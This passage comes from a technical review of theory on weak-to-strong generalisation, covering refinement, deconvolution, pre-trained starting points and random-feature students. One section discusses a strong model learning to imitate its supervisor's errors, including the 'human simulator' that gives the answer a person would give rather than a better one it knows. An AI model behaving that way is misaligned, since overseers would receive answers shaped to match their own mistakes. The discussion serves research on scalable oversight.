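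These experiments do not isolate the effect of pre-training either, because OpenAI had already fine-tuned both students as chat models. Both could have talked like a pirate on request. The results show that weak examples can elicit knowledge a model already has, but that knowledge, and the tendency to apply it, came from several stages of training.

In the closest test on models without that later training, Burns and colleagues prompted base models with five weakly labelled examples, and this worked well only in the largest. Accuracy was lower than with correctly labelled examples and rose with the quality of the supervisor, as Theorem 4.3 would suggest. So pre-training alone can be enough for the inference step, at least in large models on familiar language tasks. The test covered only that step, not the whole refinement method, because the models were not then trained on their own answers.

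### What may shift and what may not

Somerstep and colleagues study refinement in a more general setting in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. Their central assumption, latent concept shift, is that the base model and its ideal aligned version use the same concepts and differ only in how often they use each one. The questions stay the same, and so do the strong model's answers to a given question under a given concept. The supervisor's answers under a concept may change when developers align the supervisor, which allows for errors that the strong model cannot predict.

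The assumption suits the pirate example, where the aligned model should know as much about films as before and only talk differently. It is less natural for mathematics, where a student that gets better at algebra must, under the theory, be making more frequent use of a concept it already had, such as careful reasoning. The theory does not cover a student that learns a new technique from its training data. Because the framework assumes that the student has prior knowledge of the target, its theorems cannot show that such knowledge is necessary.

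As before, Somerstep and colleagues want an error that goes to zero as data accumulates, and naive fine-tuning falls short of that. So does refinement, but for a different reason, which Proposition 3.2 makes precise. Let q(k) be how often the aligned model should use concept k. The refined labels use it with frequency

q̂(k) = Σ q(j) × P(infer k | examples from j)

where the sum runs over all concepts j. The probabilities on the right form a confusion matrix, a table of how often the strong model infers each concept when the examples come from a given one. Refined labels match the ideal ones if the strong model always infers the right concept. Otherwise some of them come from the wrong concept.

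With five examples per prompt, the strong model in the two-concept example infers the pirate persona from pirate examples about 78% of the time. If the supervisor imitates a plain assistant as well as it imitates a pirate, the strong model recognises plain examples about 98% of the time, because it already favours that persona. If the developers want each persona half the time, and each prompt contains examples of only one, the refined labels would be in pirate speech about 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 40%, of the time, rather than the intended 50%. Refinement therefore shifts the labels towards the persona the strong model already favours, which might explain why GPT-4o-mini lost some of the pirate style on AlpacaEval.

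This is consistent with Theorem 4.3, in which the wrong-concept error shrinks to zero, because the theorem lets the number of examples in each prompt increase, while the 2025 result holds that number fixed and increases the amount of relabelled data. A developer who uses five examples per prompt will get the same share of wrong-concept labels no matter how many questions the strong model relabels. In this example, longer prompts would help, and ten examples would be nearly enough.

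Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure whose error does go to zero. It has four steps:

1. Collect many answers from the base strong model and separate them statistically into concepts.
2. Do the same with the aligned supervisor's answers, and measure how often it uses each concept.
3. Match each of the supervisor's concepts to the most similar one in the strong model.
4. Combine the strong model's version of each concept with the supervisor's frequencies.

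They call this deconvolution, because it separates a mixture that the developers can observe only as a whole. The strong model does not learn the supervisor's errors, because the procedure uses the supervisor's answers only to identify the concepts and their frequencies. If the supervisor always talks like a pirate, the procedure finds the strong model's own pirate-style answers and trains it on those.

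The proof requires that the data determine the concepts uniquely and that the supervisor's version of each concept be closer to the right match than to any other. For linear functions, the first condition requires only the linear independence mentioned earlier. When both conditions hold, the estimates converge, though sometimes very slowly. For mixtures of linear functions, the paper's figures imply that the distance to the true parameters shrinks in proportion to the number of samples raised to the power −1/8, so halving that distance takes about 256 times as much data.

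For a real language model, the procedure is impractical at almost every step. Separating the model's concepts requires knowing how many there are and what mathematical form they take, and nobody knows either. The base model must also express the target concept often enough for it to appear in the sample. If it talked like a pirate once in a million answers, developers would need many millions of answers to find the persona, whereas a few examples in a prompt can bring it out.

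Somerstep and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on the pirate task. They constructed a source that mixed a desirable persona with an undesirable one, sorted its answers into clusters, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the cluster most similar to the weak labels. The student fully learned the desirable persona and kept its accuracy, while refinement kept the accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. This confirms that the procedure works when its assumptions hold, as they did here because the source was built to satisfy them.

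Their comparison on GSM8K is harder to interpret. GPT-3.5-Turbo did better when trained on GPT-4o's solutions than on its own refined labels, and they present the gap as room to improve on refinement. But GPT-4o is better at maths, so part of the gap may reflect knowledge that GPT-3.5-Turbo lacked, which no method of choosing among its existing concepts could supply.

### When the student can simulate its supervisor

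All of these results depend on how closely the supervisor's errors resemble other concepts the strong model has learned. In the linear example, the posterior eventually settles on the concept nearest to the supervisor. Errors that resemble another concept slow this down but need not change the outcome. If the supervisor's vector is 0.8 × pirate + 0.6 × plain assistant, each example favours pirate by 0.13 in the exponent instead of 0.53. The strong model then needs 40 examples rather than ten to reach 98%. Projection did worse on this supervisor, leaving an error of 0.32 regardless of the amount of data.

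The inference fails if some other concept matches the supervisor's labels more closely than the target concept does. The worst case is the concept of answering as this supervisor would. A strong model could well have learned it by reading enough text by the supervisor, or by others who make the same mistakes. This concept fits the weak labels perfectly, errors included, so with enough examples the model must infer it instead of the target.

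Suppose the strong model in the original example assigns this imitation concept a prior of only 1%, taken from the plain assistant concept. Each example favours imitation over pirate by only 0.4/3, or about 0.13, in the exponent, but this evidence accumulates across examples.

| Weak examples in the prompt | Error if the model cannot simulate its supervisor | Probability of imitation if it can | Error if it can |
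|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 7% | 0.09 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 16% | 0.01 |
| 25 | below 0.001 | 58% | 0.14 |
| 50 | below 0.001 | 98% | 0.38 |

The error falls at first, because the examples quickly rule out plain assistant. It is lowest at about nine examples and then climbs towards 0.4, the supervisor's own error. With 50 examples, the model that can simulate its supervisor does far worse than the model that can't, even though it has all the other model's knowledge as well. The target is in the convex hull throughout, so meeting the hull condition does not prevent this. Projection would do no better, because the hull now contains the supervisor, and projecting the weak labels onto it would leave them unchanged. Deconvolution would also fail if it matched the supervisor directly to the strong model's concepts, because imitation would be the closest match.

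Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix, where they extend their theory to the models of Xie and colleagues. Their proof includes a condition meant to exclude a supervisor whose answers coincide with one of the strong model's other concepts, a case they call "obviously problematic". Their experiments were very unlikely to reveal the problem, because the prompts contained at most five examples, and in the calculation above an imitation concept does almost no damage at that length. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also unlikely to have learned how Falcon 7B answers when pretending to be a pirate.

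Experiments with deliberately wrong labels show that large models can infer a consistent pattern of error. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested models on prompts in which every label was the opposite of the correct one, so a model that followed the examples would score below chance. The largest models did, but the GPT-3 models only dropped to about chance. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models given reversed labels for film reviews agreed with those labels about 52% of the time, which is also close to chance. Min and colleagues found that random labels do little harm, perhaps because, unlike reversed labels, they follow no rule. Larger models are better at finding the rule behind reversed labels.

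*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions, made models worse at following reversed labels, and that further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability. The chat models that Somerstep and colleagues used may therefore have been less likely than base models to pick up a supervisor's consistent mistakes. This is another reason to be cautious about applying their results to pre-training alone.

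One of Somerstep and colleagues' own experiments came close to this kind of failure. They wanted the strong model to write more stories about women in male-dominated jobs, and used biographies of famous women as weak labels, with factual errors added on purpose. One biography called the astronomer Vera Rubin a botanist. When they had the strong model infer the values behind these answers, it treated the errors as part of the concept. They report that it picked up "toxic values" because the examples consistently misrepresented what the women had achieved.

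They replaced the inference with a simpler request, showing the strong model one biography at a time and asking for an improved version. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 8.97 out of 10 for accuracy before training, 7.80 after naive fine-tuning and 9.03 after training on the improved biographies. The share of its stories that were about women rose from 71% to 96%. Without several examples to compare, the strong model has less opportunity to learn the supervisor's habits, but it also has to recognise each error on its own. One improved biography still included the false claim, left over from the corrupted version, that the engineer Judith Love Cohen had saved a stranded Arctic expedition.

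Human supervisors make imitation much more likely. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they are trained on so much human text. A model trained naively on human labels might then give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a better one, a failure known as the human simulator. Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may understate this problem, because their student models had not been trained to imitate small language models. In their simplified experiments with artificial errors, students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate, though the added confidence term could help even when imitation was easy.

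In the three-concept example, an imitation concept with a prior of 1% becomes more probable than the target after about 23 examples. If it were as common in the training data as the target, it would be more probable, on average, from the first example. Using fewer examples would not solve that problem, and developers who do not know the correct answers could not tell from the labels which concept the model had chosen.

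## Pre-training as the starting point of learning

Somerstep and colleagues treat the student as choosing among complete behaviours it has already learned. Pre-training might help in a more modest way, by giving the student a better starting point. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights in small steps, so where it ends depends partly on where it begins. Yao and colleagues use this idea to argue that pre-training is essential. In their theory, a concept is a direction in space, and pre-training turns the student roughly towards it before it sees any weak labels.

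### A concept as one direction

The theory uses a single-index model, in which an input x is a list of d numbers and the correct answer depends on only one weighted sum of them:

answer = f(t·x)

Here t is the target direction, a vector of length one, and f is a fixed curve that turns the sum t·x into an answer. Learning the concept means finding t. The weak supervisor labels inputs with f(w·x), and the student answers f(u·x) and adjusts u, where w and u also have length one. The student's correlation with the target, c = u·t, is 1 if it has found the target and 0 if u is at right angles to t. The squared distance from the target is 2 − 2c, so a supervisor with a correlation of 0.5 is at a distance of 1, and a student at right angles to the target is at about 1.41.

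The student and supervisor have the same form in this model, so the student can be stronger only by having a better starting point. It lacks the greater capacity that some proofs without pre-training rely on. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies students without pre-training and calls the pre-trained start a "complementary source of advantage".

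The shape of f determines how hard t is to find. If f mostly rises, even a poor guess at t gives a clear signal about which way to turn it. The information exponent, p, measures how weak that signal is. It is 1 if f has an overall upward or downward trend across the data, 2 if it has no trend but an overall curvature, like a parabola, and 3 or more if it has neither. Yao and colleagues assume that p is at least 3, which they take to represent difficult abilities such as complex reasoning. One example is f(z) = z³ − 3z. When z follows a standard bell curve, the function's falling middle cancels its rising ends, so its average slope is zero.

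The inputs alone give some information about the target. They are spiked data, which have variance 1 in every direction except one, the spike, where the variance is 1 + λ. The spike stands for the dominant concept in the pre-training data, and its correlation with the target, ρ, represents how relevant pre-training is to the task. Yao and colleagues chose this model because the internal activations of language models also vary mostly along a few directions.

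### Why a random start stays near a right angle

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction u is almost at right angles to any particular target. Its correlation c with the target is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. From there the student learns by gradient descent, turning u slightly with each new example to reduce its error on that example. On average, these turns pull u towards the target with a strength proportional to c^(p−1), or about 0.0001 when p = 3 and c = 0.01. Each example also pushes u towards or away from the target at random, with a strength of about 1.

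Suppose the student trains on 10,000 examples, one per dimension, and scales each turn by 1/10,000 to keep training stable. Ignoring constants and the spike, the pulls add up to about 0.0001, while the random pushes partly cancel and add up to about 0.01. The correlation therefore ends up still around 0.01, and most of its change is noise. Ten times as many examples would not change this result much.

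*Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models* (Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen, 2025) proves a version of this for spiked data. With far fewer than d² examples, a randomly initialised student makes essentially no progress on a hard concept. Yao and colleagues adapt the result to a number of examples proportional to d, which they consider typical of weak-to-strong experiments. They assume that the supervisor's correlation with the target does not shrink as d grows, and conclude that such a student must do worse than its supervisor.

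The student in this proof trains on correct labels, so weak supervision does not cause its failure. The strong ceiling is below the supervisor's performance. Researchers would not normally call such a model strong, and in the 2023 experiments the ceiling was above the supervisor's performance. The proof also does not explain how the supervisor came to know the concept, since a supervisor of the same form, with a random start and the same amount of data, could not have learned it either.

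The proof also covers only hard concepts, relatively little data and one way of training. It leaves open whether a student with no pre-training can beat its supervisor on a concept it can learn from correct labels.

### A better start from unlabelled data

Yao and colleagues model pre-training as principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the direction along which unlabelled data varies most. In spiked data, that direction is the spike. PCA can detect it when λ exceeds 1/√α, where α is the number of examples per dimension. With four examples per dimension, λ must exceed 0.5. PCA does not distinguish a direction from its opposite, so the student tries both and keeps the one that fits the weak labels better.

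If the spike is close enough to the target, the student now starts in a region around the target where training on weak labels tends to move it closer. The region contains every direction whose correlation with the target is at least some threshold τ, and its size does not depend on d. For any student u in the region, Theorem 3.3 in the paper gives

gradient(u)·(u − t) ≥ μ|u − t|² − φ|u − t|

The gradient is the direction in which the student's average error on the weak labels rises fastest, and training moves the opposite way. The number μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards the target, and φ is the most that the supervisor's systematic errors can shift the gradient. The right-hand side is positive when the student's distance from the target is greater than φ/μ, and a small step of training then brings the student closer to the target on average. Within that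 distance, the supervisor's errors may outweigh the pull.

Theorem 3.5 turns this into a limit on the student's error after T steps. Apart from a term that vanishes as d grows, the expected squared distance is at most

A·(2 − 2τ) + (1 − A)·(2φ²/μ² + 7δG/μ)

where A starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as training goes on. The quantity 2 − 2τ is the squared distance at the edge of the region. The other bracket is where the bound ends up. It contains a part due to the supervisor's errors and a part due to the randomness of training, which depends on the step size δ and on G, a limit on the size of the gradients. Yao and colleagues read the formula as an early phase of improvement followed by a plateau set by the supervisor's bias.

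Jones-McCormick and colleagues had already shown that a PCA start works with correct labels when there are slightly more than d examples. They also found that even a start far better than random, with a correlation that does not shrink with d, can lose that correlation during training. Yao and colleagues address this by proving that, under their conditions, the student stays in the region throughout training.

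### Whether the bound shows the student overtaking its supervisor

Theorem 3.5 limits the student's distance from the target but does not compare it with the supervisor's. To make the comparison, set u equal to w in the inequality above. A student with the supervisor's own parameters fits the weak labels perfectly, so its error on them is zero and cannot fall any further. The gradient there is also zero. If the supervisor is inside the region, the inequality becomes

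0 ≥ μ|w − t|² − φ|w − t|

and therefore φ/μ is at least |w − t|, the supervisor's distance from the target. The final level of the bound contains the term 2φ²/μ², so it is more than twice the supervisor's squared distance.

The bound is no better earlier in training. The theorem requires φ/μ to be at most √((1 − τ)/2), so the supervisor's squared distance is at most a quarter of 2 − 2τ. Both quantities in the weighted average are then at least twice the supervisor's squared distance, and so is the bound at every step. The theorem therefore cannot show that the student does better than its supervisor, although it might.

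Now suppose that the supervisor is outside the region. The student starts inside, so it is closer to the target than its supervisor before it has seen a single weak label. In that case the theorem guarantees only that training will not cost the student its lead. Neither case establishes that a student that starts behind its supervisor can overtake it. (Strictly, Yao and colleagues define success by prediction error, not distance, and on spiked data the two need not rank models in the same order.)

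The region for which they can prove all this is also very small. They calculate its size for three example functions, only one of which, based on the hyperbolic tangent, has an information exponent of at least 3. For that function the region extends about 0.6 degrees from the target, so the student would have to start with a correlation of about 0.9999, which means knowing the concept almost perfectly from pre-training. The theorem also requires such small steps that, by the paper's formulas, the bound would fall appreciably only after at least hundreds of millions of examples per dimension.

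Yao and colleagues acknowledge that these are worst-case figures. They set out to prove that a region exists whose size does not depend on d, and the theorem does so. This matters because a random start gets further from any such region as d grows. Their simulations, rather than the theorem, address how good a start a student needs in practice.

### Simulations with good and poor starts

In the main simulation, d is 200 and the supervisor's correlation with the target is 0.5. Yao and colleagues gave the student one of four starting correlations, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9, and trained it on weak labels for 2,000 steps. The student that started at 0.1 never overtook its supervisor. Those that started at 0.7 and 0.9 improved quickly, levelled off, and then declined slowly towards the supervisor's level.

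The successful students were closer to the target than their supervisor from the start, although Yao and colleagues describe them as breaking through the supervisor's baseline. The supervisor's distance from the target is 1.0, while students with starting correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 begin at distances of 0.77 and 0.45. Their early improvement still matters because it improves on the strong model's own starting point, which is a stricter standard than the supervisor's baseline.

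An appendix contains a better test. There Yao and colleagues varied the learning rate and included a student with a starting correlation of only 0.4, at a distance of 1.10, which put it behind the supervisor. With learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, this student overtook its supervisor too. They take this as evidence that weak-to-strong generalisation is not just a product of a good start. (At a learning rate of about 0.01, every student collapsed to a distance of about 1.4, no better than a random direction.)

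Simple geometry can explain most of these results. Suppose the student's initial errors are unrelated to the supervisor's, and training moves the student along the shortest path from its starting direction to the supervisor's. Partway along, the student's direction is a mix of the two, so their errors partly average out. The table shows how close the student gets to the target if training stops at the best moment.

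| Starting correlation | Starting distance | Smallest distance on the path | Supervisor's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random start) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

Real training doesn't have to follow the shortest path, but it shows the same pattern. A student that starts at 0.1 has almost nothing to gain, one that starts at 0.4 can overtake its supervisor, and all students end up at the supervisor's level if training goes on too long. A student can therefore start with less knowledge than its supervisor and still overtake it, provided it makes different mistakes.

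A randomly initialised student can at best equal its supervisor on this path. This supports Yao and colleagues' conclusion for a reason that does not depend on the concept's difficulty or the amount of data. Weak labels alone cannot show where the supervisor is wrong, so the student needs information from another source.

In this model, though, that information need not come from a separate stage of pre-training. The spike is a property of the inputs, and the weakly labelled examples have the same inputs. Yao and colleagues use as many examples for PCA as for fine-tuning, so a student without pre-training could run PCA on its fine-tuning inputs and start equally well. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (2023) gives related results for ordinary supervised learning, where a large spike close to the target can greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs. The student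 here needs some knowledge of how the inputs vary, which language models get mainly from pre-training because fine-tuning datasets are so much smaller.

The simulations provide little evidence about hard concepts, because the ones they use are easier than the theorem requires. The theorem assumes an average slope of zero. The main simulations use z³ − 3z, which meets that condition only if z has a variance of 1. The spike, with λ = 15, raises the variance to 1 + 15ρ² and the average slope to 45ρ², which is already 7.2 when ρ is 0.4.

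Yao and colleagues also report that the favourable region is much wider in practice than in the proof and extends to about 50 degrees. In their simulation, they fixed the correlation between spike and target at 0.65, an angle of 49.5 degrees, and checked the conditions at the student's starting point after PCA. With the two stronger spikes, the pull towards the target (μ) was comfortably larger than the supervisor's bias (φ). With the weakest, φ was larger, at 0.49 against 0.40 for μ. This shows that the region can reach at least 49.5 degrees, but it does not locate the edge. The supervisor's correlation was also 0.65, so the student began about level with it.

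A better start does not always make learning faster, either. In *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026) studied single-index models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They proved that very strong pre-training can lengthen the student's early search for the new direction, even when the pre-training task and the new task are closely related. Yao and colleagues' tests on partly pre-trained language models are more direct evidence about real pre-training than any of these simplified models.

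### Knowing the subspace but not the direction

Awano and Suzuki assume much less prior knowledge. Their strong model starts with only the s-dimensional subspace described earlier, not the target direction within it. *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (2024) uses a similar assumption for in-context learning, where a transformer adapts during pre-training to a subspace containing the directions of all its tasks.

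In the theory, a reply's reward, which measures its quality, is a sum over several tasks, each with its own direction and subspace. The strong model is a two-layer network whose neurons are already sorted into groups, one for each task. The neurons in the target task's group point in random directions within that task's subspace, so their correlation with the target is about 1/√s instead of 1/√d, where s is the dimension of the subspace and d is the dimension of the full space. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

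The supervisor is a small network that has specialised in the target task, and its neurons already point almost exactly in the target direction. Training then has three parts:

1. The strong model generates an input, which nearly always lies in the target task's subspace.
2. The supervisor scores it, and the algorithm caps the score and transforms it by a fixed non-linear formula.
3. The strong model adjusts its neurons to agree better with the transformed score.

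The transformation makes the pull from a faint hint much stronger. Without it, the pull on a neuron is proportional to c^(p−1), as in Yao and colleagues' theory. With it, the pull is proportional to c if the reward function is symmetric around zero. For p = 4 and s = 128, the pull on a typical neuron is then 128 times stronger at the start. The correlation grows by a roughly constant percentage with each step until the neuron is close to the target.

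The number of examples needed is roughly s^(3/2). It would be closer to s if all the generated inputs were in the right subspace, but an occasional input outside it can push neurons out too, so the proof requires smaller steps to limit this effect. The following table uses figures that Awano and Suzuki derive or cite to show how much each ingredient contributes when d = 10,000, s = 100 and p = 4, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

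| What the learner has | Approximate number of examples |
|---|---|
| Random start, ordinary gradient descent | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Start within the subspace, ordinary inputs and labels | 10,000,000,000 |
| No subspace, but transformed labels and a suitable algorithm | 10,000 |
| Start and inputs within the subspace, transformed labels | 1,000 |

A better starting point alone reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of 100, but the task remains infeasible because inputs from the whole space still add noise in all 10,000 dimensions. Most of the saving comes from the training method, which needs no prior knowledge. Even when p is 4, an algorithm that transforms its labels can learn the direction from about d correctly labelled examples without pre-training. Yao and colleagues therefore describe a limitation of ordinary gradient descent, which other methods can avoid with roughly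 the amount of data their paper assumes. In this example, knowing the subspace reduces the number of examples needed by a further factor of ten.

As evidence that real models have this kind of knowledge, Awano and Suzuki cite work that extracted linear representations of more than 500 concepts from large models. This work supports the idea that models store concepts in few dimensions, but it does not show that a model can have information about the subspace but not the direction, which is the situation their theory describes.

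### What "surpassing" the supervisor means here

Awano and Suzuki say the strong model surpasses its supervisor because it learns the target task while keeping abilities the supervisor never had. Their guarantee is limited by the supervisor's error, so it does not show that the strong model becomes more accurate than the supervisor on the target task, which is what Burns and colleagues measured.

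Their simulation illustrates the difference. It has two tasks in a space with d = 1,024 and s = 128, and the correlation between the tasks' directions is 0.3. After 10,000 steps of training on the supervisor's scores, the target neurons that started with a large enough correlation and the right signs reached a correlation of about 0.95 with the target task's direction. The supervisor's neurons were copies of that direction with a little noise added, and the description implies that their correlation with it was about 0.995. The student therefore learned the direction well, but its neurons probably matched it less closely than the supervisor's did. The neurons for the other task kept a correlation of about 1.0 with that task's direction, so the student did not lose that skill.

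Standard fine-tuning did much worse on both counts. Awano and Suzuki trained the same network on the true reward for the target task, using inputs drawn from the whole space. After 20 million steps, the target neurons had not converged. Meanwhile, the neurons for the other task had turned towards the target and reached a correlation of about 0.8 with it, so the network was forgetting the other task before it had learned the target task.

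Related skills are the most vulnerable to this kind of forgetting. A neuron that already points in a direction similar to the target starts out more aligned with it than the target task's own neurons, which start at random in their subspace. In the theory, forgetting occurs when the correlation between the two tasks is above roughly 1/√s. In the simulation, this threshold is about 0.09, and the actual correlation is well above it at 0.3. When the student trains on its own inputs, those inputs lie almost entirely in the target task's subspace and barely affect the other neurons. The proof also requires the other tasks to have more neurons than the target task, or to matter less to the total reward.

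This comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones, because the two methods also differ in where their inputs come from and whether they transform the labels. Awano and Suzuki point out that even with transformed labels, standard fine-tuning would still need at least about d examples if its inputs came from the whole space. The decisive advantage is that the strong model can choose which inputs are labelled. A perfectly accurate supervisor labelling the same inputs should work at least as well.

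The proof also leaves out part of the network. It tracks the directions of the first-layer neurons but not the second layer, which determines how much each neuron contributes to the predicted reward. Awano and Suzuki note that fitting the second layer to the weak labels in the usual way would push the contributions of all the other tasks' neurons towards zero, because the supervisor's scores contain no information about those tasks. The student would keep the right directions for its old skills but would no longer use them. They suggest that penalising changes to the second layer's original values might prevent this, but they have not proved it.

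## The case that pre-training is not required

In the theories so far, the student has an advantage that it gained before seeing any weak labels. Other researchers have studied students that start from random or zero weights, learn only from the supervisor's labels, and can still become more accurate than the supervisor. This works when the supervisor's mistakes are less regular than its correct answers, because the student can then learn the regular part of the labels without learning most of the mistakes.

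### Averaging out random error

Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions, and a random 30% of its labels are wrong. Nothing in a question indicates whether its label is wrong, so the student cannot learn to predict the mistakes. Its best strategy on new questions is to give the most common label for questions of that kind. With 25 labelled examples of a kind, the most common label is correct about 98% of the time, and with more examples it is almost always correct. The student can therefore become almost fully accurate, although its supervisor was right only 70% of the time.

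Averaging also works across supervisors. If three supervisors are each right on 70% of questions and err independently, all three are right on 34.3% of questions and exactly two are right on another 44.1%, so the majority is right on about 78%. If they always err on the same questions, the majority is right on only 70%.

These ideas are much older than weak-to-strong generalisation. In 1988, Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved that a learner with enough labels can recover the correct rule even when some are randomly flipped, as long as fewer than half are wrong. Leo Breiman's bagging (1996) trains many models on random resamples of the same data and combines their votes.

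To average labels, a student must treat some questions as alike, but if it treated them all as alike, it would give them all the same answer. Averaging a real supervisor's repeated labels for one question would rarely help either, because a weak model usually makes the same mistake each time it sees the same question.

### A wider network with random features

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that a student can correct such repeatable mistakes without pre-training. Like Oliveira and Paquette, they studied two-layer networks. The first layer computes fixed, random features of the input, and training adjusts only how the second layer combines them into an answer. The supervisor has few units and learns from unlimited correct data, so its errors come only from its small size. The student has many more units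 but learns only from the supervisor's labels.

Some geometry shows what the student can gain. Treat each function as a vector, and let the target, t, have length one. The supervisor learns the closest function to t that its features can produce. If its squared error is L, that function splits into two parts:

supervisor = (1 − L)·t + r

Here r is the spurious part of what the supervisor learned. It is at right angles to the target and has squared length L(1 − L). When L = 0.1, the supervisor has learned the target at 90% of its proper size, plus r. The reduced size adds 0.01 to its error and r adds 0.09. A student that learned the shrunken target and ignored r would have an error of 0.01, a tenth of the supervisor's.

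With early stopping, the student leaves much of r unlearned. Starting from zero, it learns each component of the labels at a different speed. A wide random-feature network learns simple, smooth functions first. The spurious part depends on which few features the supervisor happened to have, and much of it is made up of more complicated functions that the student learns slowly. The table shows the student's error if it learns the target 20 times faster than the spurious part.

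| Training time | Error along the target | Error from the spurious part | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 | below 0.001 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| 60 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.091 |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

At the best moment, the student has less than a sixth of its supervisor's error. If training never stops, it copies the supervisor exactly.

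A student that ignored r completely would have an error of L², the quadratic rate that Oliveira and Paquette proved for one family of targets.

Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit on such gains. A student that starts from zero and learns some share of each component cannot produce a function longer than the one that labelled its data. That function has length √(1 − L), so the student's squared error is at least

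(1 − √(1 − L))²

which is never less than L²/4. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's could in principle be as low as 0.003. If the supervisor's error is 0.9, when always answering zero would give 1, the student's cannot fall below about 0.47. Medvedev and colleagues showed that a limit of this kind holds for a broad class of learning rules and for any features, including pre-trained ones. In these models, then, even pre-training cannot make up for a nearly useless supervisor.

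The limit applies to squared error and need not hold for right-or-wrong answers. If "yes" is coded as 1 and "no" as −1, and 30% of the labels are flipped at random, a student that averages the labels will predict 0.4 where the correct answer is 1. Its squared error is 0.36, but its prediction always has the correct sign. Wu and Sahai studied classification with weak labels that are close to random guesses, and found conditions under which the student still learns to classify correctly. However, their student's features suit the task better than the supervisor's do, and according to Yao and colleagues, the model's inputs are meant to represent features learned in pre-training.

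Medvedev and colleagues assume a supervisor with unlimited data, which real supervisors do not have. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* studies students and supervisors trained with a penalty on large weights, and shows that the student's error can fall at a faster rate than the supervisor's as the amount of data grows. Zeinalpour and Najafi worked out when random-feature students improve on their supervisors, and one of their experiments covers a case where their theory predicts no improvement.

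### Learning a hard feature from easy examples

A student whose first layer never changes cannot learn new features. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) proved in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that a student starting from small random weights can learn a feature that its supervisor cannot use.

Each input in their model has three patches. Two contain signals that indicate the correct label, as a face or a tail might indicate a dog in a photograph, and the third contains noise. Some signals are easy, while hard signals come in two opposite versions, ν and −ν, which both indicate the same label. The supervisor is a linear network that adds up weighted patches, so any weight that makes ν count towards "dog" makes −ν count against it. It can do no better than guess on inputs with only hard signals. The student's units respond only to positive sums, so one unit can detect ν and another can detect −ν.

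In their simulation, 40% of inputs had only easy signals, 30% had only hard signals and 30% had both. The supervisor was 85% accurate, the score expected from a model that is right on the 70% of inputs with an easy signal and guesses on the rest. It could use the easy signal to label nearly all the inputs with both signals correctly, and the student could also learn the hard signal from those inputs. The supervisor's guesses on the hard-only inputs favoured neither answer, so about 75% of all inputs with a hard signal had the correct label, and the student could average out the mistakes.

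The result depended on how much data the student had. With 75 weakly labelled inputs, it memorised the labels and did no better than its supervisor on new inputs. With 2,000, it also memorised the labels, including the wrong ones, but still outperformed its supervisor on new inputs, a pattern researchers call benign overfitting. With 20,000, it learned the signals first and reached near-perfect accuracy, but its accuracy fell as training continued and it began to fit the wrong labels.

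The gains were smaller on real images. Oh and colleagues trained networks to classify pairs of handwritten digits as both odd or both even. They made the digits 4 to 9 the hard signals by dimming them to 2% of their normal brightness. With 1,000 labels from a supervisor that was 85.9% accurate, a convolutional network reached 88.3%. With 500 labels it did slightly worse than its supervisor, and with 2,500 it did better by less than a percentage point. The student's accuracy typically varied by one to four points between runs, so these results support the theory only weakly.

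The proof also requires inputs with both kinds of signal to be more common than inputs with only the hard kind. If the two kinds never appeared together, the student would see the hard signal only with the supervisor's guesses as labels. The hard signal is hard only for the supervisor, and the student can learn it from a random start, unlike the hard concepts in Yao and colleagues' theory.

### Regularisation and variance

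Even a linear student that starts with no knowledge of the task can outperform a linear supervisor of the same size. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fitted both by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. The student can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was too small.

For example, suppose the supervisor is trained without a penalty on two examples per coefficient, and the noise in its labels is as strong as the signal. Its squared error, excluding unavoidable noise, is 1, no better than always predicting zero. A student with plenty of weak labels and the right penalty learns the supervisor's coefficients at half their size, and its error is 0.5. Scaling down helped the student without prior knowledge in the convex-hull example for the same reason. But if the developers had given the supervisor the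 best penalty, its error would have been 0.41, and no student of this kind could have beaten it.

Moniri and Hassani found that a student can beat even a perfectly tuned supervisor if its penalty is better suited to the task, for instance by being lighter on the coefficients that matter most. They suggest that such a penalty could reflect either a better architecture or better pre-training, so this result doesn't show whether pre-training is required. Another result in the paper depends directly on pre-training, because the student learns an easy, task-specific part of the target from its supervisor but has already learned a hard part in pre-training that the supervisor cannot learn.

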